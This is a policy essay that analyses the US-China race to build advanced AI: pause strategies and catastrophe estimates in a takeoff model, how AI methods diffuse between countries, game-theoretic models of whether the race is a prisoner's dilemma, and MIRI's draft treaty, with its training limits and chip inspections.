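The fuller model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the leader's own work carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI. Both numbers also come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them only as an example, so the results below describe a scenario and are not forecasts.

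If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety, the chance falls to 29%. If both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%.

These figures make a lone pause look almost as good as a joint one. Much of the benefit comes from safety research. In the model, a year of it at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64%, and the extra compute lets a paused leader learn about twice as fast. The pause also comes at the start of the takeoff, before the follower's systems become dangerous. The leader restarts just as the follower catches up, then pulls ahead again, because at the same level of capability the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed.

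Above all, Gan assumes that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes. He suggests that the winner might make a "defensive intervention", but acknowledges that this is an assumption, and it is a very large one. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a country could win such a race for good only by permanently disabling its rival, which they regard as a catastrophe in itself.

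Gan also ran the model with the danger lasting until both countries finish. The table compares the two versions when the follower races throughout:

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if danger ends at the first finish | Chance if danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and sells all its compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
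| Spends 5% of its compute on capability and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Stays under a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

In the second version, a lone pause achieves very little because the follower still builds the same dangerous systems, while learning about safety half as fast as the leader. A joint pause also works less well without the assumption. If both countries stop for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7% in the first version and 79% in the second. But two countries can agree to stop for that long, whereas a leader pausing alone must restart after 12 months to keep its lead.

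Takeoff speed also matters. If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best pause a leader can make alone leaves a 49% chance of catastrophe, even when the danger ends once the first developer finishes.

### Rules that make things worse

Two of the rules in the table can make catastrophe more likely than it is in an open race. A risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep each month's danger under a limit. A lag on research models requires a company to do its AI research with models that are some months old. For a leader with no rival, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the lag lowers it to 68%. With a rival racing, the ceiling raises the global chance from 80% to 97%, and the lag raises it to 87%.

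The ceiling and the lag both slow the leader most towards the end of the takeoff, when its systems are most powerful and each month is most dangerous. The follower then catches up, so two countries run very dangerous systems at the same time. The follower accounts for 13 percentage points of the risk in the open race, 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the lag. Fixed limits on research compute do better because they spread the delay over the whole takeoff.

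This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's advice. The group suggested a lag of about nine months as one option, but considered a well-run system of risk limits ideal. It wanted most of the delay to come late, when the risk is highest and smarter AI could help with safety research. That makes sense if nobody is close behind. But the group acknowledged that more time at lower levels might be better if rivals can easily steal or copy the leader's models, which is closer to the situation Gan describes.

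The finding also assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the danger lasts until both finish, the open race already carries a 99% risk, and neither rule makes it worse. Risk ceilings can backfire when a reckless rival is close and an early finish by the leader would have protected everyone, but the finding therefore doesn't show that they are generally harmful.

### How large the lead is

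An individual company has almost no lead to use up. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on an index that combines many tests, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. With a raw lead near zero, the formula gives a catch-up time near zero at any level of diffusion. Only a halt by all the leading American companies could use their lead over China.

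Most measurements of that lead compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight model is Chinese, so the comparison gives some indication of China's lag. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that this model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed model on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average open-weight lag since January at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

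The gap looks wider in hacking. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's figure as six to seven months.

The gap is wider still on tests that developers can't see in advance. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, but only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish. *How far behind are open models?* reports a similar split across 17 tests, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, in which case the smaller figures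 would understate the gap.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. This percentage can't be compared directly with a lag in months. In Raschka's comparison, Kimi scored about 8% below the leader, and the closed developers had taken three months to cover that difference.

The United States' raw lead over China could reasonably be from three months to eight or more. If diffusion supplies 80% of China's progress, the United States could stop for about six months at the low end and 16 at the high end. The lead is also uncertain because laboratories in either country may have unreleased models that are ahead of what they have published.

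A government that paused alone would also need to know when to restart. To get 29%, Gan assumes that the leader waits until the follower catches up. But one set of tests put a Chinese model two months behind, and another put the same model eight months behind. With that much uncertainty, a cautious government would restart well before the follower caught up, and would get less safety research done during its pause.

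All these figures describe a follower trying to catch up with a leader that is still advancing, and no one has yet observed a follower catch up with a leader that stopped.

### How methods spread

Whether the catch-up time is longer than the raw lead depends on how followers learn from leaders. Leaders often publish their research. In 2017, Google described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies also release weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on weights Meta had released.

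A leader can reveal a lot even when it keeps its methods secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. Arbel and Tokson consider this the most important example of diffusion, because the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which reasons in the same way.

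Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, requires only access to the stronger model. Arbel and Tokson write that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges to campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

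Gan's formula fits some of these channels better than others. A leader that stops gives its rivals no new proof that an idea works, and they soon absorb whatever it has already published. Distillation should fade more slowly, because a follower could keep querying the halted leader's best model as long as the leader sold access to it, though the follower would gain less as its own model caught up.

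A rival that steals the weights of the leader's best model can catch up almost immediately. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, so China might get a dangerous system soon after one of these companies builds it. This gives the leader a selfish reason to slow down and spend the time on security. It might then have a larger lead once its systems were superhuman than if it had raced there with poor protection.

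Some technological leads last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades because followers need factories and practical skills they can't get from a paper. AI methods spread much more easily, but the chips used to train models have some of the same protection. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

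### What would lengthen the lead

A leader can lengthen the catch-up time with export controls on chips, which mainly slow the follower's own research, or with better security and blocks on distillation, which reduce diffusion. In the six-month example, cutting either the follower's research or diffusion by 10% adds only about 0.6 months.

In Gan's fuller model, larger cuts add more to the catch-up time. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it from 12 months to 13.5. Halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9 months and lets the leader pause for longer, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 29% to 18%. Gan does not consider what these measures would cost or whether anyone could carry them out.

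Tighter security would do more if it came well before the halt. While both countries are advancing, weaker diffusion lets the gap grow. In the simple version of the model, halving d eventually doubles both the gap and the catch-up time, from 12 months to 24. The gap would take about ten months to grow halfway to its new size, so a government that tightened security on the day of the halt would miss most of the benefit.

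In late 2026, new US rules restricted Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their defences against distillation. Together, these measures delayed flagship models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

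Those reports are only weeks old, and Chinese developers may find ways around the controls. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers have already moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China plans to accept weaker models and compete on applications while it works to catch up in chipmaking, which it expects to take ten years. That is much longer than any pause the United States could manage alone.

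Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is not to squander the lead they already have. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back, so it benefits from the policy it recommends.

One objection to such measures is that they make an agreement with China harder to reach. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each country takes the other's defensive steps as a threat and responds in kind. A government that has just lost access to foreign data centres may doubt that a proposed halt is about safety. A more practical problem is that a leader limits diffusion by keeping its research secret, while the AI Futures Project wants countries in an international agreement to publish all their AI research, partly so that each can check on the others.

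A longer lead could also help an agreement, because it gives the leader more time to react if the follower cheats. But in Gan's separate analysis of agreements, the follower has less reason to cooperate when the leader expects to win more from a race. Gan doesn't connect the two effects, so his model doesn't show which is larger.

The objection applies more to export controls, which deny China things it could otherwise buy, than to security against theft. Securing model weights takes away nothing that China could openly claim, and it also keeps them from criminals and smaller states that no agreement would bind. The AI Futures Project would have the United States guard research secrets while it slows down alone and accept more leaks once there is a deal. To sign, China would have to believe that the United States would make that change.

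## Is the race to build advanced AI a prisoner's dilemma?

The United States and China might both keep developing AI even if both want development to stop. People who expect this usually call the race a prisoner's dilemma, after a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. In the AI version, each country does better by continuing, whether or not its rival stops, although both would prefer that both stop.

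In an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, each country still wants to continue if its rival continues, but would rather stop if its rival stops. This makes a treaty easier to sustain, because a country that trusts its rival to stop has no reason to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, every signatory gains by cheating, so a treaty needs monitoring to detect cheating and penalties that outweigh the gain.

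Whether the race to build advanced AI is a prisoner's dilemma or some other game depends on how dangerous countries think the technology is and how much they expect to gain by winning.

### Four payoffs and three games

*Agreements Have a Clock* gives a formula for what a country gets in each of four outcomes:

- Both countries stop: C = (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d
- It advances alone: T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c
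- Both countries advance: R = (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c
- It waits while its rival advances: S = (1 − p₁)Y − d

Y is the value of surviving, whoever is in control. Z is the extra value of having full strategic control, and χ is the share of that control the country gets if both stop or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is p₀ if neither country advances, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do. A catastrophe wipes out both Y and Z. Advancing reduces the country's payoff by c, and pausing reduces it by d.

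Gan's example sets Y at 1, Z at 4, χ at one half, c at 0.8 and d at 0.2. A country that survives under its rival's control therefore keeps only a fifth of what it would have with full control. If both countries stop and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The table gives the payoffs for three sets of beliefs about the danger. Gan works out only the first row, and the other two are new calculations from his formulas.

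| Chance of catastrophe if neither, one or both advance | Both stop (C) | Advance alone (T) | Both advance (R) | Wait alone (S) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 40% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10%, 50%, 60% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Assurance game |
| 10%, 50%, 70% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Stopping is best whatever the rival does |

In the first row, a country does better by advancing, whether its rival stops (3.2 versus 2.5) or advances (1.0 versus 0.6). In the second, it does better by stopping if its rival stops and advancing if its rival advances. By the third, a race is so dangerous that the country would rather stop even if its rival advances, and hope the rival's system turns out safe.

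With these values, the prisoner's dilemma ends once a country puts the chance of catastrophe from a single country's advance above 34%. If the value of winning, Z, falls from 4 to 1.5 and the risks stay as they are in the first row, stopping becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. If Z is 20, the threshold rises to 50%, but no value of Z can raise it above 55%. A country that stops along with its rival has a 90% chance of surviving with half the control, so advancing alone has to offer better than a 45% chance of surviving with all of it.

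Gan says that no evidence guides his values for Y and Z. His formulas also leave out the benefits, such as new medicines, that AI would bring if both countries built it, so a joint halt always scores better than a joint race. Someone who expects large benefits and little danger would prefer that both countries build it, and under those preferences the race is not a prisoner's dilemma.

### Would a country that understood the danger still race?

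Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any AI arms control agreement would be extremely unstable, because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting. He thought that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also realise that being months behind could mean being behind for good. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him at length and disagrees with him.

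The essay's other opponent is the commentator Hunter Ash, who says he is about as far from an AI safetyist as one can be. He points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them. If the safety advocates are right, a country can't build a superintelligence without also using it, so a country that stopped would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly went ahead and succeeded. He thinks deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

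In Gan's formulas, Ash's figure is about right for someone who values control vastly more than survival. With Gan's own values, 34% is enough. Aschenbrenner is right that learning about AI could make both the prize and the danger look bigger, but above 55% the size of the prize no longer matters.

Both men's arguments also depend on the race being winnable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and could then intimidate or disarm the Chinese government at an acceptable cost. It adds that an American monopoly might empower a dictator at home. If either war or dictatorship is likely, advancing alone is worth much less than 3.2.

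*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a simpler calculation. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it, that side either wins, or loses control and dooms everyone. Building it when the rival has stopped is worthwhile only if the chance of doom is below W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad doom would be. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of AI takeover at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement should be possible.

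Much of the disagreement over thresholds comes from that ratio. In Gan's numbers, catastrophe is about twice as bad as winning is good, so his threshold is 34%. Bostrom compares 1,360 extra life-years with 40 lost ones, which gives 97%. But he expects everyone to share the new medicine, so anyone who counted as he does would prefer both countries to go ahead.

The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, because a country can't lose to a rival that isn't building anything. Losing matters only if the rival might cheat. Suppose winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9 and the chance of doom is 15%. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should stop if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be at least 77% sure. Fear of Chinese or American domination therefore makes it harder for both countries to stop in an assurance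 game, but doesn't turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, ranks the outcomes the same way. It gives each country 5 points if neither races. If only one races, that country gets 3 points and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that cooperation is far from unrealistic once the leading countries understand the risks.

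Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, including its builders. A state that understood this would have no incentive to defect and would want to help enforce a ban. If catastrophe is certain, Gan's formulas give advancing a payoff of −0.8 whatever the rival does, which is always worse than the payoff for stopping.

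They suspect that people who expect defection are imagining a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of death. They accept that a reckless state might take that bet, and that some governments may believe those are the odds. To deal with those governments, they want a coalition of major powers that would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' survival and, as a last resort, use military force.

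Their conclusion follows from their premise, but governments would have to accept that premise. They mention that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. But there is no agreement about superintelligence like the agreement about what a nuclear bomb does to a city. Governments could study the same evidence carefully and still reach very different estimates.

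### RAND's model

RAND, whose mathematicians invented the prisoner's dilemma, has applied it to AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose, once and simultaneously, between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that puts less into reducing risk. It assumes that one of them will build AGI. The first to do so gets a payoff A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both also bear a shared penalty, which represents dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

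Each country has an even chance of being first when both choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's average payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting the shared cost. If this gain is larger than the shared cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what RAND calls a coordination game, which has the same structure as the assurance game. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2, so the countries could sustain careful development if they both thought the shared cost was above 2.

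Under RAND's assumptions, a country never does better by staying careful while its rival accelerates. One country accelerating is enough to create the full shared risk, so the second can join in without adding to the danger. Gan's third case arises because two reckless countries are more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this might be true and that it would change the game.

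In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. A country might then stay careful because it expects its rival to respond to any acceleration by accelerating permanently. This threat works well if AGI is probably many rounds away and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. The threat is weaker if AGI might arrive in the next round, because little time would be left to punish anyone. Arms control often benefits from rivals knowing that they will have to deal with each other for decades, but two countries that expect superintelligence within a few years have much less time in which to carry out such threats.

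The careful country in RAND's model is still building AGI, so the model is more about pacing than stopping. So is the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026). Their "moratorium" means taking every precaution, and a country that observes it can still win. Their model is more useful for showing what happens when one country is ahead. They assume that the winner causes a catastrophe 15% of the time if it raced and never if it paused, and they measure the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

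Suppose two equal countries are in a contest where the winner gets everything and a burst of speed helps a lot. The formulas in Roussel and colleagues imply that both will race if they think a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game. Above 8.9, each does better by pausing even if the other races. Both thresholds fall if winning is less decisive or if luck plays a larger part.

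Suppose one country is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both choose the same pace, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning is good. The leader does better by pausing, even if the follower races, because it will probably win anyway. The follower does better by racing, because cutting corners is its best chance of getting in front. They choose differently even though they agree completely about the danger, so agreement about the facts may be enough to get both countries to pause when they are evenly matched, but not when one is this far ahead.

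One paper argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would move the world towards a stable moratorium. It cites expert statements, American polls and the safety institutes that several governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that concern spread, but not how bad the leaders of the United States or China think a catastrophe would be compared with losing to the other. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the paper, accepts that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect the benefits of racing to outweigh the harms.

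Companies may face a similar choice even if they care only about money. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the best system gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose racing together would raise each firm's profits by 20% a year, and safety research advances at half the racing speed. Matching that pace would cut annual profit growth by about 10 percentage points, so both firms would prefer to slow down together if racing carried a constant annual risk of disaster above roughly 10%.

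Preferring to pace doesn't guarantee that the firms will do so. At low levels of risk only racing is stable, and at high levels only pacing is. In between, both are stable, and the firms may get stuck racing because each expects the other to race. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast research doesn't rule out a race. The firms in this model ignore everyone else's losses, so companies that cared about the public would have more reason to slow down.

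### More rivals, and rivals who know more

The stakes also depend on how many parties are racing and how much they know about each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assumed that everyone would race and asked how careful they would be. In their model, several teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to be enormously powerful. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The chance of disaster depends on how careful the winning team was.

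Adding teams can make a disaster more likely, because some team is more likely to be close enough to win by cutting corners. More hostility between teams can also raise the risk, since a team that hates to see a rival win will give up more safety to prevent it. Both effects are worse when taking risks matters more than skill. These findings support an agreement among a few leading parties, reached before others catch up.

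*Racing to the precipice* also finds, more surprisingly, that the risk rises as teams learn more about each other. A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much safety it must sacrifice to take the lead. The leader can work this out too, so it has to sacrifice some safety to stay ahead. Teams that don't know where they stand have less reason to think that a small sacrifice of safety will decide the race.

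This seems to contradict *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide a new system for some time before releasing it, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break an understanding. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and his colleagues' model choose their precautions once and can't react to each other afterwards, so information about a rival only helps them judge how reckless to be. When the parties can slow down or speed up in response to what they see, the same information also lets them reward restraint. Publishing how capable each country's systems are could therefore be harmful in an open race and useful once the countries have agreed to slow down.

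Being behind also seems to make real people less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found this among people playing a simplified version of the race, though governments may not behave like participants in an experiment.

### Kreps's case for going faster

In all these models, haste is dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays that offer differing views on this. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or how they intend to use it, and so may assume the worst and strike early. She compares this to 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises, including those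 in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

A faster race would shorten this period if rivals could follow one another's progress through published test results and signs of how much compute each was using. Kreps also expects AGI to help keep the peace. It could simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out and warn leaders how an opponent might interpret their actions. Rivals might adopt common methods for running such simulations without giving up control of their own systems.

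Kreps focuses on war through misunderstanding, which the other models mostly leave out or combine with other harms. A slow race between secretive governments could be more dangerous than a quick and open one. But most of the benefit in her argument comes from openness, and she concedes that openness has its own prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may put itself at a disadvantage. A race gives both states more to hide. She also says little about systems that their makers can't control. If haste makes those more likely, it could end the ambiguous period by causing the catastrophe.

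She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage, who argues against her in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to his schedule. If the period of uncertainty is going to be short anyway, governments gain little by shortening it further. Brundage thinks competition is already making companies cut corners. He points out that leading developers now give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months.

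### When the two sides disagree

RAND's model assumes that both countries assess the risks and benefits in the same way. Roussel and colleagues likewise treat the severity of a catastrophe as known to both countries, and leave differing beliefs for later work. Real governments may disagree, and a single government can be enough to start a race.

Suppose one country holds the beliefs in the first row of the table and its rival holds those in the second. The first country will advance whatever its rival does. The rival would stop if the first country did too, but it knows that won't happen, so it advances for a payoff of 0.4 instead of 0.3. If the rival holds the third row's beliefs instead, it will stop and wait. The first country, which is less frightened, then gets what it considers the best outcome, and the rival faces what it believes is a 50% chance of catastrophe.

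Two countries that hold the second row's beliefs might still race if each suspects that the other doesn't share them. Under those beliefs, a country needs to be only 11% sure that its rival will stop for stopping to be the better choice. With milder fears, such as a 35% chance of catastrophe if one country advances and 50% if both do, it needs to be 83% sure. Countries that are barely worried enough to want an agreement therefore need the most trust to make one.

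Developers won't come to trust each other much by talking about their fears. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and that Amodei agreed. They may well have meant it, but a developer that intended to keep going would have reason to say the same thing, because it would gain if its rivals believed it and stopped.

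In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that the other might be a type that never stops racing. If their trust is low, both race until disaster strikes, even when both would have been willing to stop. With more trust they can stop at once, but they may still race. Quickly seeing whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help, because each firm may then wait for the other to stop first. Verification can eventually show that a rival has stopped, but not what it believes, and so not whether it would start again at the first good opportunity.

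A government can't prove that its estimate of the danger is correct. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record of how often one escapes control. A government that thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% can dismiss a rival's estimate of 50% as a mistake, or as a trick to make it give up its lead.

A government that convinces its rival that it is terrified of a race can also convince it that cheating would go unanswered. An agreement depends partly on each country's threat to resume development if the other cheats. At the start of a pause in Gan's takeoff scenario, when racing would carry an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat therefore isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower from cheating.

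## What would a worldwide halt have to limit, and could cheating be detected?

Countries that agreed to a joint halt would need to know what work to stop and how to tell whether the others had stopped. Inspectors can't measure superintelligence itself, so the most detailed proposals start from things inspectors can measure, such as the number of chips in a building and the electricity it uses.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, drafted a complete treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. MIRI describes the treaty's numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

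### Who would have to join

MIRI wants every country to join eventually, because a superintelligence built in any country could kill people all over the world. The treaty would begin with the United States and China, where most frontier developers work. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up, so the two governments would have roughly that long to bring in everyone else.

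They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, such as keeping the register of chips and adjusting the limits. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes signing a treaty led by China awkward. MIRI suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States.

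### How much training to allow

The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The last column of this table shows how long that training would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster anyone could keep without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Operations used in training | Rule in MIRI's draft | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
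| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | A week to two years |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |

To get approval, a developer would hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the operations required. On-site inspectors from both countries would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could exempt safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the ban's threshold.

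The ban is strict by 2025 standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier, had already taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. MIRI set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, and because developers keep learning to get more from the same computation. Between 50 and 100 existing models already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Anyone could download many of them, so a treaty couldn't recall those. The draft instead caps any further training of old models at 10²³ operations.

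MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could safely test for that. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised training over the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated purpose.

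Another possible yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability p that it assigned to each word that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p. If the model always gives the right word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and if that probability improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Perplexity could reveal an improvement that came from a better method and used no extra computation, but a tester can't calculate it until the model exists.

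Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what makes models capable, and developers could game it. For instance, they could make a model less confident in all its predictions, which would worsen its score without changing which word it ranked most likely. A limit on perplexity might also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text.

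MIRI's limits would count the operations used in reinforcement learning, so they leave less room for this, but they don't account for better methods. A treaty would probably need a cap on computation, which inspectors can check in advance, and tests of finished models to show when the cap has become too loose. MIRI's draft provides for such tests. Using both would make the treaty more complicated. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, found that complete bans on a weapon have generally held up better in war than rules with exceptions, although the United States and the Soviet Union managed some very complicated peacetime limits.

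### Counting chips and restricting research

Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to put every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until somebody certified its destruction.

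Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them.

The owners of declared chips could keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. Training requires much faster connections between chips, so inspectors could insist on slow cables. They could also install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun some of an operator's declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

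Limits on chips would gradually stop working if research continued. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in a week without telling the inspectors. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation required by a factor of about seven. The draft would therefore ban research into better ways of training general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips.

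To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. MIRI thinks this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But it concedes that a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be hard to find.

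### Suspects, holdouts and the end of the halt

A country that suspected a hidden project could ask for a challenge inspection. If the council approved, the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Employees who reported a violation could claim asylum abroad.

Either the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself, because the council needs consensus and they would be its only members at first. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their satellites and spies, but the draft's inspection process would be weakest against the two countries whose compliance matters most.

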